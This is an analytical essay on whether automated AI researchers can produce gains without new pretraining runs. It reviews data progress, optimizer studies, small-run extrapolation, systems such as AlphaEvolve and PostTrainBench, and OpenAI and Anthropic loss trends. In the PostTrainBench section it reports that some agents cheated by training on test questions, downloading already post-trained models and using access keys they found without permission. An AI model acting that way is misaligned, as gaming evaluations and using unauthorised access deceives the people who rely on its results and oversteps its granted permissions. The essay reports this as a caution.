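Epoch AI's second explanation for the missing gains draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Epoch AI thinks most of the improvement came from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of ten times a year would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency, and their designs don't look different enough for that. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter text heavily, generate more of it with other models and choose it to suit the tasks they care about. Companies that supply training data have revenues of a billion dollars or more.

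Distillation can save an especially large amount of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI isn't fully convinced that data explains all of the progress, because some studies that exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved performance as much as using 12 times the compute. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to 3.7 times the compute. Making both changes was equivalent to about 15 times the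 compute over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, well below the 44 times expected if the separate gains multiplied.

Data quality may matter more for tiny models like these. Patel and Han suggest that bad text harms a small model more because it has less spare capacity. Large runs also need so much text that, after strict filtering, the developer would have to repeat the remaining text many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The small scale also biased the experiment against model improvements, because many of them are meant to keep very large runs stable or affordable.

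If data is the main source of progress, a compute-poor actor is better off than Gundlach and colleagues' results alone would suggest. It can get nearly the full value of data findings in small models, and some of that value in its existing model through mid-training. Automated researchers are also well suited to making such findings. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data look like things an AI system could find by trying different mixtures and measuring the results. But a filter that helps a small model may do nothing for a frontier one, so the actor could easily overestimate the value of its findings.

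### Discoveries usually start small

Many important innovations came from experiments that used little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half could have been developed with no more compute than GPT-2's training took, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The original transformer paper's experiments used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 1,000 Blackwell-class chips could do in under a minute.

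Among innovations that needed significant compute, the total required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. An actor with 1,000 chips could still perform that much computation in two weeks.

More seriously for our purpose, the list contains only innovations that big labs later adopted, often after much larger tests that Barnett didn't count. It also leaves out failed experiments, so we can't tell how many other ideas looked just as promising in a small experiment and then failed. There may be many. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

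### What happened with optimizers

Comparisons of optimizers at several model sizes show how hard it can be to tell which ideas will still work at larger scale. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. For the smaller models, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change improved the results. They then used the pattern in those settings to predict good ones for the largest models.

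Many alternatives to the AdamW optimizer came with claims of a twofold speed-up. Wen and colleagues found that these claims often came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon's benchmark scores were no better than AdamW's. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

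Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, blamed the hyperparameter settings. Each output of a layer adds up contributions from all its inputs, so when AdamW moves every weight by a fixed amount, a wider layer's output changes more. A layer 32 times as wide therefore needs a learning rate about 32 times lower. Muon limits how much one update can change a layer's output, so for most layers its learning rate can stay the same as width grows. This way of setting learning rates, called μP, lets researchers tune a small model and use the same settings to train a large one, with the learning rates adjusted for width where needed.

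When Qiu and colleagues combined μP with weight decay inversely proportional to width, Muon and two related optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Muon's speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1 times when they scaled its settings by a rule that works for AdamW. Wen and colleagues had adjusted Muon's learning rate for model size but kept its weight decay constant, which probably explains much of the decline they found in its speedup.

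A later paper by the same group, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speed-up over AdamW rose from about 10% to 20–30%. In an 8-billion-parameter run, the new version of Muon finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the team chose the settings for both optimizers by hand.

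The ranking of optimizers can change with model size and training setup. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that a simple kind of optimizer could beat AdamW on small models when each update used a large batch of text, but lost that advantage on larger models. At 720 million parameters, the optimizers AdEMAMix and MARS performed much better than the others. Wen and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement with their own results to batch size and tuning.

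Muon may have an advantage at very large batch sizes that small experiments don't show. Large clusters work best with such batches, and *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* found that AdamW became unstable as batches grew while Muon kept working. An actor with few chips has little reason to try batches that large. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that Muon's advantage in image-generation models held steady from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but its extra calculations used up some or all of the time it saved.

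A poorly tuned baseline can also make a real improvement look larger than it is. One proposal was to change Muon's weight decay during training. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that about 90% of the reported gain disappeared in small models once the ordinary version was tuned equally carefully. The remaining gain was small but grew with model size. A small lab could have accepted the idea because of the inflated gain, then rejected it after a fair test and missed a benefit that matters more in large models.

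Muon did work at large scale. Moonshot used a version of it to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that the loss never spiked during the run. So a discovery from small experiments can work at the frontier. But in 2025, someone relying on one of the most careful small-scale comparisons available might have dropped Muon.

### Whether more researchers can replace more compute

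Automated researchers might make up for a shortage of compute by designing better experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far this is possible from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They describe a company's research effort as

F = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

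K is the compute used for experiments, L is research labour, and γ sets their relative importance. The key number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies raise their ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. Labour can largely replace compute if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits research no matter how many researchers there are.

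Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58. They then changed K from raw compute to the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, assuming that bigger models require bigger experiments. The new estimate was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. Research effort rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if σ is zero.

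The same history supports both estimates. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought much more of it per employee, which suggests they were substituting compute for researchers' labor. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. Companies kept paying for these experiments anyway, which suggests that nothing could replace them.

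The 27 observations, one for each company and year, can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This comes close to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. We still think the second version better describes the problem of an actor with little compute, at least when the actor wants to know what will work in a frontier-size run. This doesn't apply to the actor's own small models, because it can test those at full size.

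### Extrapolating from small runs

Optimists can reply that labs routinely predict the results of large runs from small ones, so nobody needs to test every idea at full size. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version through a factor x:

number of frontier experiments = x × research compute / frontier training compute

If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run is just as informative as the full run, x is 1,000. An actor with 1,000 Blackwell-class chips can do about 28% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year. At that value of x, the same compute is enough for about 280 useful experiments of 10²³ FLOP each. Whitfill and Wu note that a constant x doesn't affect their estimate of σ. But if automated researchers learned to extrapolate better than people do, x would rise and they would need less compute for each useful result.

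There is good evidence that small runs can show which recipes will work at larger scale. Hoffmann and colleagues correctly predicted from smaller runs that Chinchilla would outperform Gopher. In Wen and colleagues' 2025 comparison, settings predicted from models of up to about half a billion parameters gave AdamW a loss within 0.003 of the best they found at 1.2 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's better scaling exponent in three days on eight old V100 chips by training models of many sizes and comparing the slopes. A test at a single size would have shown only a moderate lead.

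But the 2020 scaling law was also an extrapolation from small runs. Later studies traced its errors partly to the small size of the models, a parameter count that left some parameters out, and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training. None of these would have looked serious at the time, and labs spent about two years training models that were too large for their data. The prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters also looks doubtful, given the results at 8, 30 and 72 billion, though those runs used different settings and amounts of data.

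Such mistakes are easy to make because loss changes so slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues give the relationship as

relative change in compute = (relative change in loss) / α

If α is 0.05, the low end of published estimates, a 2% error in the loss becomes a 40% error in the compute-equivalent gain. To detect an improvement worth 10% more compute, a researcher has to measure the loss to within half a percent and tune both recipes equally well. That is feasible in a small model, but predicting the same difference in a model hundreds of times larger is much harder, because a slight error in the slope can change the prediction by more than the gain itself.

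Large labs have the same difficulty, but they can check a prediction at several intermediate sizes before risking a frontier run. An actor with 1,000 chips can do some of this too, by testing an idea at 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP and dropping it if the gain shrinks. It would then have to extrapolate over the last factor of 1,000 in compute, a much smaller range than Gundlach and colleagues covered. We expect this to work fairly well for improvements whose gains stay at a steady factor or grow smoothly from small sizes.

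Some improvements have no effect, or do harm, until a model is large enough, so small experiments can't reveal them. Epoch AI points out that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on GPT-2. Forethought argues that more compute makes such ideas easier to find as well as more valuable, since a big enough gain shows up even in a crude test. If so, a compute-poor actor's automated researchers would tend to miss the discoveries that depend most on large runs, and the recipe discoveries they did accumulate would be worth less than their number suggested.

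## What automated AI researchers have found so far

The argument's second premise is that most of the value of automated researchers' discoveries depends on a new pretraining run. We can check this against the public results now available for several of these systems. For each, we describe what it searched, how much the search cost, and which step of the ladder its findings require before they help anyone.

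### Faster programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves computer programs by trial and error. A person supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Google's Gemini models then suggest changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes several uses of the system inside Google. One search found a better way to assign jobs to machines in the company's data centres, recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another made a matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A third made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster. Google DeepMind doesn't give the cost of these searches, but says that optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

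A faster kernel often shortens training only slightly. A kernel that is 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its old time. If that 19% saving shortens training by 1%, the kernel took only about 5% of training time before the speedup.

All three findings belong on step 1 because they don't change the weights. The scheduling rule would do little for an actor with little compute. On 1,000 chips, 0.7% is seven chips, and a cluster that runs a few large jobs probably benefits less from better scheduling than Google does. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of Google's upcoming AI chips, but the ladder doesn't cover that finding because using it requires new chips rather than new training.

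In a fourth finding on step 1, from Chen and colleagues' *AVO*, an agent wrote an attention kernel in seven days. Other companies have used AlphaEvolve. The payments company Klarna used it to double the speed at which it trains a transformer, according to daily.dev, a site that summarises technical news. Gains that large may mean nobody had optimised the original code very carefully. Anant Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, says AlphaEvolve has been generally available since July 2026, so a small actor could pay for this kind of search.

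### Better settings for small models

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described autoresearch, a system in which an AI agent edits a short program that trains a small language model. After each change, such as a different learning rate, the agent trains a model for five minutes and measures its loss on held-out text. It keeps the change if the loss fell and undoes it otherwise. VentureBeat reports that 126 experiments in one overnight run lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte.

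Karpathy then let the agent work for two days on nanochat, a cheap training program that produces a model about as good as GPT-2. The agent tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. People had already tuned nanochat for months, but the agent found a table of weights that they had forgotten to regularise (regularising keeps weights from growing too large). adlrocha's *Auto-research* puts the cost of one nanochat run at $48 on eight H100 chips, compared with about $43,000 for training GPT-2 in 2019.

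The search was cheap too. If each of the 700 experiments took five minutes on one chip, they used about 58 chip-hours. That would cost about $175 at the roughly $3 an hour implied by nanochat's price, not counting the cost of running the agent.

Almost all the changes that autoresearch kept were to pretraining settings. In one run described by Garry's List, the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, including changes to learning rates, the number of layers, the length of the warm-up and how far back some layers can attend. Someone who already has a finished model could do very little with these changes.

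Some of the changes probably suit only small, short runs. For example, the agent halved the amount of text in each batch, which lets a model make more updates in five minutes. A lab with 100,000 chips has good reason to prefer very large batches. VentureBeat says the improvements transferred perfectly to larger models, but Fortune (2026) points out that the larger model in Karpathy's test was still fairly small.

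In less than a year, agents had become much better at the kind of work done in autoresearch. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, June 2025) tested agents on 19 tasks made from successive records in a public competition to train a GPT-2 model as fast as possible. In each task, an agent received the previous record-holder's program and had to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with hints as detailed as an outline of the code. The agents struggled even with the hints. We don't count anything from this test as a discovery because every improvement in it was already known.

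### New architectures

ASI-Arch, a system from researchers in Shanghai, searches for new forms of linear attention, which uses a fixed-size memory. It proposes a design, trains a model with it, analyses the result and uses the analysis to propose the next design. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system ran 1,773 experiments and discovered 105 state-of-the-art architectures. The best one improved on the human-designed DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2, another human design.

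We are cautious about this result for several reasons. "Three times" compares two gains, so the improvement could still be small. If Mamba2 beat DeltaNet by half a point, the new design would beat DeltaNet by about a point and a half. The winners were also chosen from 1,773 designs, so some of their lead may be luck. If all the designs were equally good and only random variation separated their scores, the best would still score about 3.4 standard deviations above average. Repeating the winners' training would remove much of that luck. Finally, the comparison was limited to linear attention, so it doesn't show that a winning design would beat the full attention used in many strong models.

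*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a more recent and much smaller search, in which a group of agents evaluated 63 candidates. Their best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to an existing kind of linear attention. The existing memory is a table of numbers, and what the model reads from it depends on the current token. The new memory is a single list of numbers that supplies the same context to every token.

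The two memories together predict each token's value, and both change to reduce the error. Suppose, to simplify, that the list contributes 1 and the table contributes 2, while the correct value is 5, so the error is 2. The list changes first, say from 1 to 2, and the table then changes to reduce the remaining error of 1. Information that is useful everywhere therefore tends to go into the list, leaving more room in the table for details.

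The agents' design beat three recent rival designs during the search and stayed ahead when the researchers trained all four at about 1.3 billion parameters. It is therefore better supported than any single ASI-Arch design, though frontier models are far larger.

Architectures like these normally need a new pretraining run, but linear attention is a partial exception because it can be retrofitted to a model that is already trained. GLM-5's developers did this with Gated DeltaNet, and the resulting model was cheaper to run but worse at finding information in long texts. Retrofitting these newer designs would probably have the same result.

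### Post-training an existing model

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests AI agents on a kind of research that actors with little compute can do. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, and ten hours on one H100 chip. It has to find data, choose a training method and improve the model's score by itself.

The agent's budget of ten hours on one chip is tiny compared with pretraining. Qwen3-4B, one of the base models, has 4 billion parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3-8B, that training used around 60,000 times as much compute as the agent gets.

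In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the model developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. By November the gap was smaller. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-4B averaged 4.5% on seven tests, the version trained by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%, and Alibaba's own version averaged 44.8%. The agent closed 79% of the gap between the base model and Alibaba's version. Its version beat Alibaba's by 93.5% to 84.0% on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software tools correctly, but did much worse on ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests, scoring 13.6% against 49.2%.

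These gains seem larger than an actor with a frontier model would get. The base model scored 4.9% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing would give about 25%, so it must often have failed to give an answer in a usable form. Part of the improvement therefore came from teaching it to answer questions at all, which a finished frontier model can already do. The agents were also catching up with what Alibaba's engineers had done, which shows competence but doesn't require discovering a new method.

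Some of the agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading an already post-trained version of the model, or using access keys they came across to generate training data without permission. Anyone who relied on such agents would need to check their results carefully.

Another system, *Athanor* (2026), lets agents run post-training from start to finish on public data, for about $12,000 in chip time and model use. Once it removed the practical obstacles to running experiments, the clearest remaining limit was that the agents' ideas were too similar.

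### What the laboratories disclose

Frontier labs say more about how much research their agents do than about what the agents find. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI contributes to the company's AI research, how well people oversee it, and where the compute goes. Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, adds that Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research but didn't operate fully autonomously in any part of it. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

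We can't tell from the published figures what share of Anthropic's discoveries came from Claude. An agent can lead a week of experiments that find nothing, and one good idea from a person can be worth more than all of them. We also can't tell whether Claude mostly worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning or kernels. Anthropic said that 6% of research compute went to safety in a sample week in July, but that doesn't show how Claude's work was divided among those three areas.

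OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### Counting by step

The table includes only searches that reported a specific result. "4 or 5" means that a finding can go into a new small model at step 4, but needs a frontier-size run at step 5 to improve a frontier model.

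| System | What it searched | Cost of the search | Result | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Rules for scheduling jobs | Not disclosed | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered | 1 |
| AlphaEvolve | A matrix-multiplication kernel | Days of experiments | 23% faster, with 1% off Gemini's training time | 1 |
| AlphaEvolve | A FlashAttention kernel | Days of experiments | Up to 32.5% faster | 1 |
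| AVO | An attention kernel | Seven days | Up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on PostTrainBench | Post-training for a 4-billion-parameter model | Ten hours on one H100 per attempt | 79% of the gap to the official version closed | 2 |
| Athanor | A full post-training process | About $12,000 | A model post-trained from public data | 2 |
| Autoresearch | Pretraining settings | About 700 short runs | 11% off a small model's training time | 4 or 5 |
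| ASI-Arch | Linear attention | 1,773 experiments | 105 new designs | 4 or 5, perhaps 3 |
| Context-First DeltaNet search | Linear attention | 63 evaluations | One design, tested at 1.3 billion parameters | 4 or 5, perhaps 3 |

Four of the nine results need no training, two need only post-training, and three normally need a new pretraining run. None of the nine came from a search for retrofits. By this count, an actor that can't pretrain can use most of the public results from automated researchers.

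But the count depends heavily on what we treat as one finding. If we counted every improvement separately, the 105 architectures and 20 pretraining settings would outnumber everything else, and nearly all the discoveries would seem to need a new pretraining run.

The size of the gains matters more, and we can compare a few of them in doublings. Cutting nanochat's training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours is worth

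log₂(2.02 / 1.80) ≈ 0.17 doublings

while cutting Gemini's by 1% is worth about 0.014. So the pretraining discovery looks about twelve times as valuable. The comparison is unfair to AlphaEvolve, however, because a large team of specialists had presumably already optimised Gemini, and even 1% is hard to find in a program like that. We can't convert the post-training scores to doublings without knowing how much extra pretraining would have given the same result.

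None of the gains measured on a whole job is large. Nothing in the table resembles the switch to the transformer or Chinchilla's rebalancing of parameters and data, which together accounted for most of the doublings in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of past progress. A single discovery of that kind by automated researchers could outweigh all the gains in the table.

### What the public record leaves out

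Public projects tend to use short experiments that can be scored automatically. One chip can run 288 five-minute autoresearch experiments a day, or between two and three attempts at PostTrainBench. A thousand Blackwell-class chips can't quite finish one pretraining run of 10²³ FLOP in a day. An agent that improves by trial and error therefore learns much faster from small models and kernels. It also needs a score that a computer can calculate, such as a kernel's speed or a model's loss.

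This favours step 1, where a timing test takes little compute, and pretraining settings for tiny models, which might not help at frontier size. Discoveries that show up only in large pretraining runs are almost entirely missing, as are those from very large reinforcement-learning runs, which few public projects can afford.

AI labs don't publish their best training recipes. For example, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR had access to figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute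 used for each. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Those figures might have shown where the improvements came from.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The results in our table are much too small to explain a speed-up of that size. Some of it probably comes from agents writing code and running people's experiments faster, without discovering anything themselves. The rest could come from discoveries that nobody outside Anthropic has seen.

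We therefore don't think the public record supports the second premise, but the record can't refute that premise either. Among discoveries missing from the record, a higher share may well need a new pretraining run, since a lab preparing a frontier-size run has a strong incentive to look for ways to improve it.

### Searching without pretraining

The table mostly reflects where people told the systems to look. An actor with little compute would give different instructions, and an automated researcher told that no large pretraining run was possible would have little reason to spend time on one. Redirecting these systems takes little work. Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open mathematical problems and set up most of the experiments within hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to about 75% of the problems and improved on them in 20%.

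Agents are also getting better at deciding what to try. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a research programme is harder than choosing the next step, but the actor could choose the programme itself.

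It is harder to predict how much such a search would find. An ideal experiment would give the same agents the same budget with and without pretraining allowed, and compare how much they improved a strong model. We know of no such experiment. PostTrainBench comes closest, because its budget is far too small for useful pretraining. Agents' scores on it have risen quickly, but the agents started from weak models that had a lot of room for easy improvement.

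*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems built specifically for this kind of work. DataMaster lets agents explore different ways of preparing data and share what they learn, while ANDES generates new training data and uses diagnostic reports to decide what to generate next. RSI-Dojo produces many post-training tasks so that developers can make an agent a better researcher by training it on its attempts at them. An actor with a strong model could likewise use an AI researcher's own work on step 2 to improve it.

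Experiments might also take less compute. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains research agents with a second model that predicts experiment results, so the agents need fewer real runs. This could help an actor that has plenty of compute for running models but little for training them. However, the predictions might be least reliable for unusual ideas, because the second model would have seen few similar experiments.

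Retrofits look like an especially good target for automated search, because a computer can measure both how much faster the altered model runs and how closely its predictions match the original's. Oddly, none of the systems in the table looked for them. Wang and colleagues used 1.2 billion tokens to convert Qwen3-8B to latent attention. We estimate this conversion would take about a day on one Blackwell-class chip, so an actor with 1,000 chips could test about 1,000 variants a day. For a model the size of GLM-5, each test might need all 1,000 chips for two hours or more, which would allow up to about ten tests a day.

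Most such discoveries would make the model cheaper to run, but faster programs can save only a limited amount. By Epoch AI's figures, large training runs already reach 30% to 50% of their chips' maximum speed, so perfect kernels and scheduling could make the same training at most 2 to 3.3 times as fast, or 1 to 1.7 doublings. Running a model may leave more room for speedups, because the chips often wait for data from memory. Retrofits and quantization can go beyond this limit because they reduce the amount of work.

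Post-training has no such obvious limit, but researchers may run short of ideas for it. Athanor's agents tended to propose similar ideas, even though they had the tools and compute to run experiments. An actor with little compute might run thousands of copies of one model, all with much the same habits. If their ideas overlap as much as those of Athanor's agents did, additional copies would mostly repeat experiments that others had already done.

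## How much recent progress came through new base models

The large labs have improved their models both by pretraining new base models and by further training existing ones. Comparing the gains from each gives a rough idea of how much progress an actor stuck with one base model would miss.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models, a figure labs normally keep secret. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR. OpenAI tested them all on the same held-out sample of its own code.

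Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in the text, we take the probability that the model gave to that token before seeing it. We then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity would be

(−ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 − ln 0.8) / 3 = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77

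Scores on OpenAI's code improved from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 with GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). They then changed very little for almost three years. GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 still scored about the same as the much older GPT-4.5. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

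Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of the released models. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A drop of 0.117 takes nine months at the new rate and would have taken more than five years at the old one. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

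### Compute, recipes or familiar code

Part of the fall must come from larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI hasn't published one, so we can only make a crude estimate.

Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten. Log-perplexity fell by 0.034 between the two, from 0.91 to 0.876. GPT-6 Astra took almost 10²⁷ FLOP, about five times as much as GPT-4.5. If ten times the compute lowers log-perplexity by 0.034, five times the compute lowers it by

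0.034 × log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.024

The actual fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra was 0.115. If GPT-6.2 took about as much compute as GPT-6, extra compute explains only a fifth of that fall.

The estimate could be wrong in several ways. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a worry that the chart doesn't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if each new token covered 3% more code, GPT-4's score would have been about 0.94 with the new tokenizer, and GPT-4.5's true improvement would have been about 0.06. Extra compute would then explain a little over a third of the later fall. It would explain more if GPT-4.5's training went badly and OpenAI got less from the compute than it should have.

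Still, we think most of the fall probably came from something other than compute. Similarly, according to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the industry's recent growth in capability, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run.

Better recipes may explain the rest, but so may training data that looks more like the test. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, objected that a model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it is no better at anything else. Ivanov tested this objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by measuring the log-perplexity of 19 models with public weights on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mix. The three scores rose and fell together, which suggests that a focus on code doesn't distort the results much. But these were other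 companies' models, and the test code didn't come from the developers' own codebases.

OpenAI could settle much of this with two tests. It could score the same 13 models on recent text unrelated to its code to see how much of the improvement is general. It could also train small models of several sizes with the GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 recipes and compare how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same loss, which would separate the effect of compute from that of the recipes.

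The sudden break in the trend may also make research look faster than it was. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the discoveries came gradually, and the company applied them together once it had a large pretraining run that worked. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, log-perplexity fell by an average of only about 0.04 a year.

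gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but it fits the dates. It would also mean that OpenAI itself spent two years in something like the position of a compute-poor actor, with recipe discoveries that its current models couldn't use.

Anthropic's figures show a gentler change. The company measures loss on its own data, so we can compare only the shape of its curve with OpenAI's. 机器之心 lists 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, a fall of about 0.02 a year. The lowest loss for a model released since then is 0.237, for Fable 5.2. If we include an unreleased model from November, at 0.225, Anthropic's loss has fallen about twice as fast since April as it did before. Techkoll reports that METR also sees an acceleration at Anthropic in 2026, but a less clear one.

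### Progress without a better base

OpenAI's models went from answering questions to solving hard mathematics problems and writing software, while their log-perplexity barely changed. The progress must have come from something other than better text prediction.

Researchers already knew that a finished model could be improved a great deal. In 2023 Tom Davidson and three colleagues surveyed ways to improve a model without expensive retraining, such as letting it use tools, prompting it to work in steps, or having it write many answers and choosing the best. They converted each published result into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would improve the model by the same amount. Most of the methods were equivalent to using five times the training compute, and some to using 20 times. Where a method needed fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much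 as the original training.

Those gains apply to particular tasks. A web browser helps a model look up facts but doesn't help it with algebra, so we can't multiply the figures together. Current models already include many of these methods. The survey is good evidence that early models had a lot of unused ability, but it is little help in estimating how much is left in a 2026 model.

Reasoning models are a more recent example. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table uses his figures, as 机器之心 reports them. The two companies' loss figures are not comparable.

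| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
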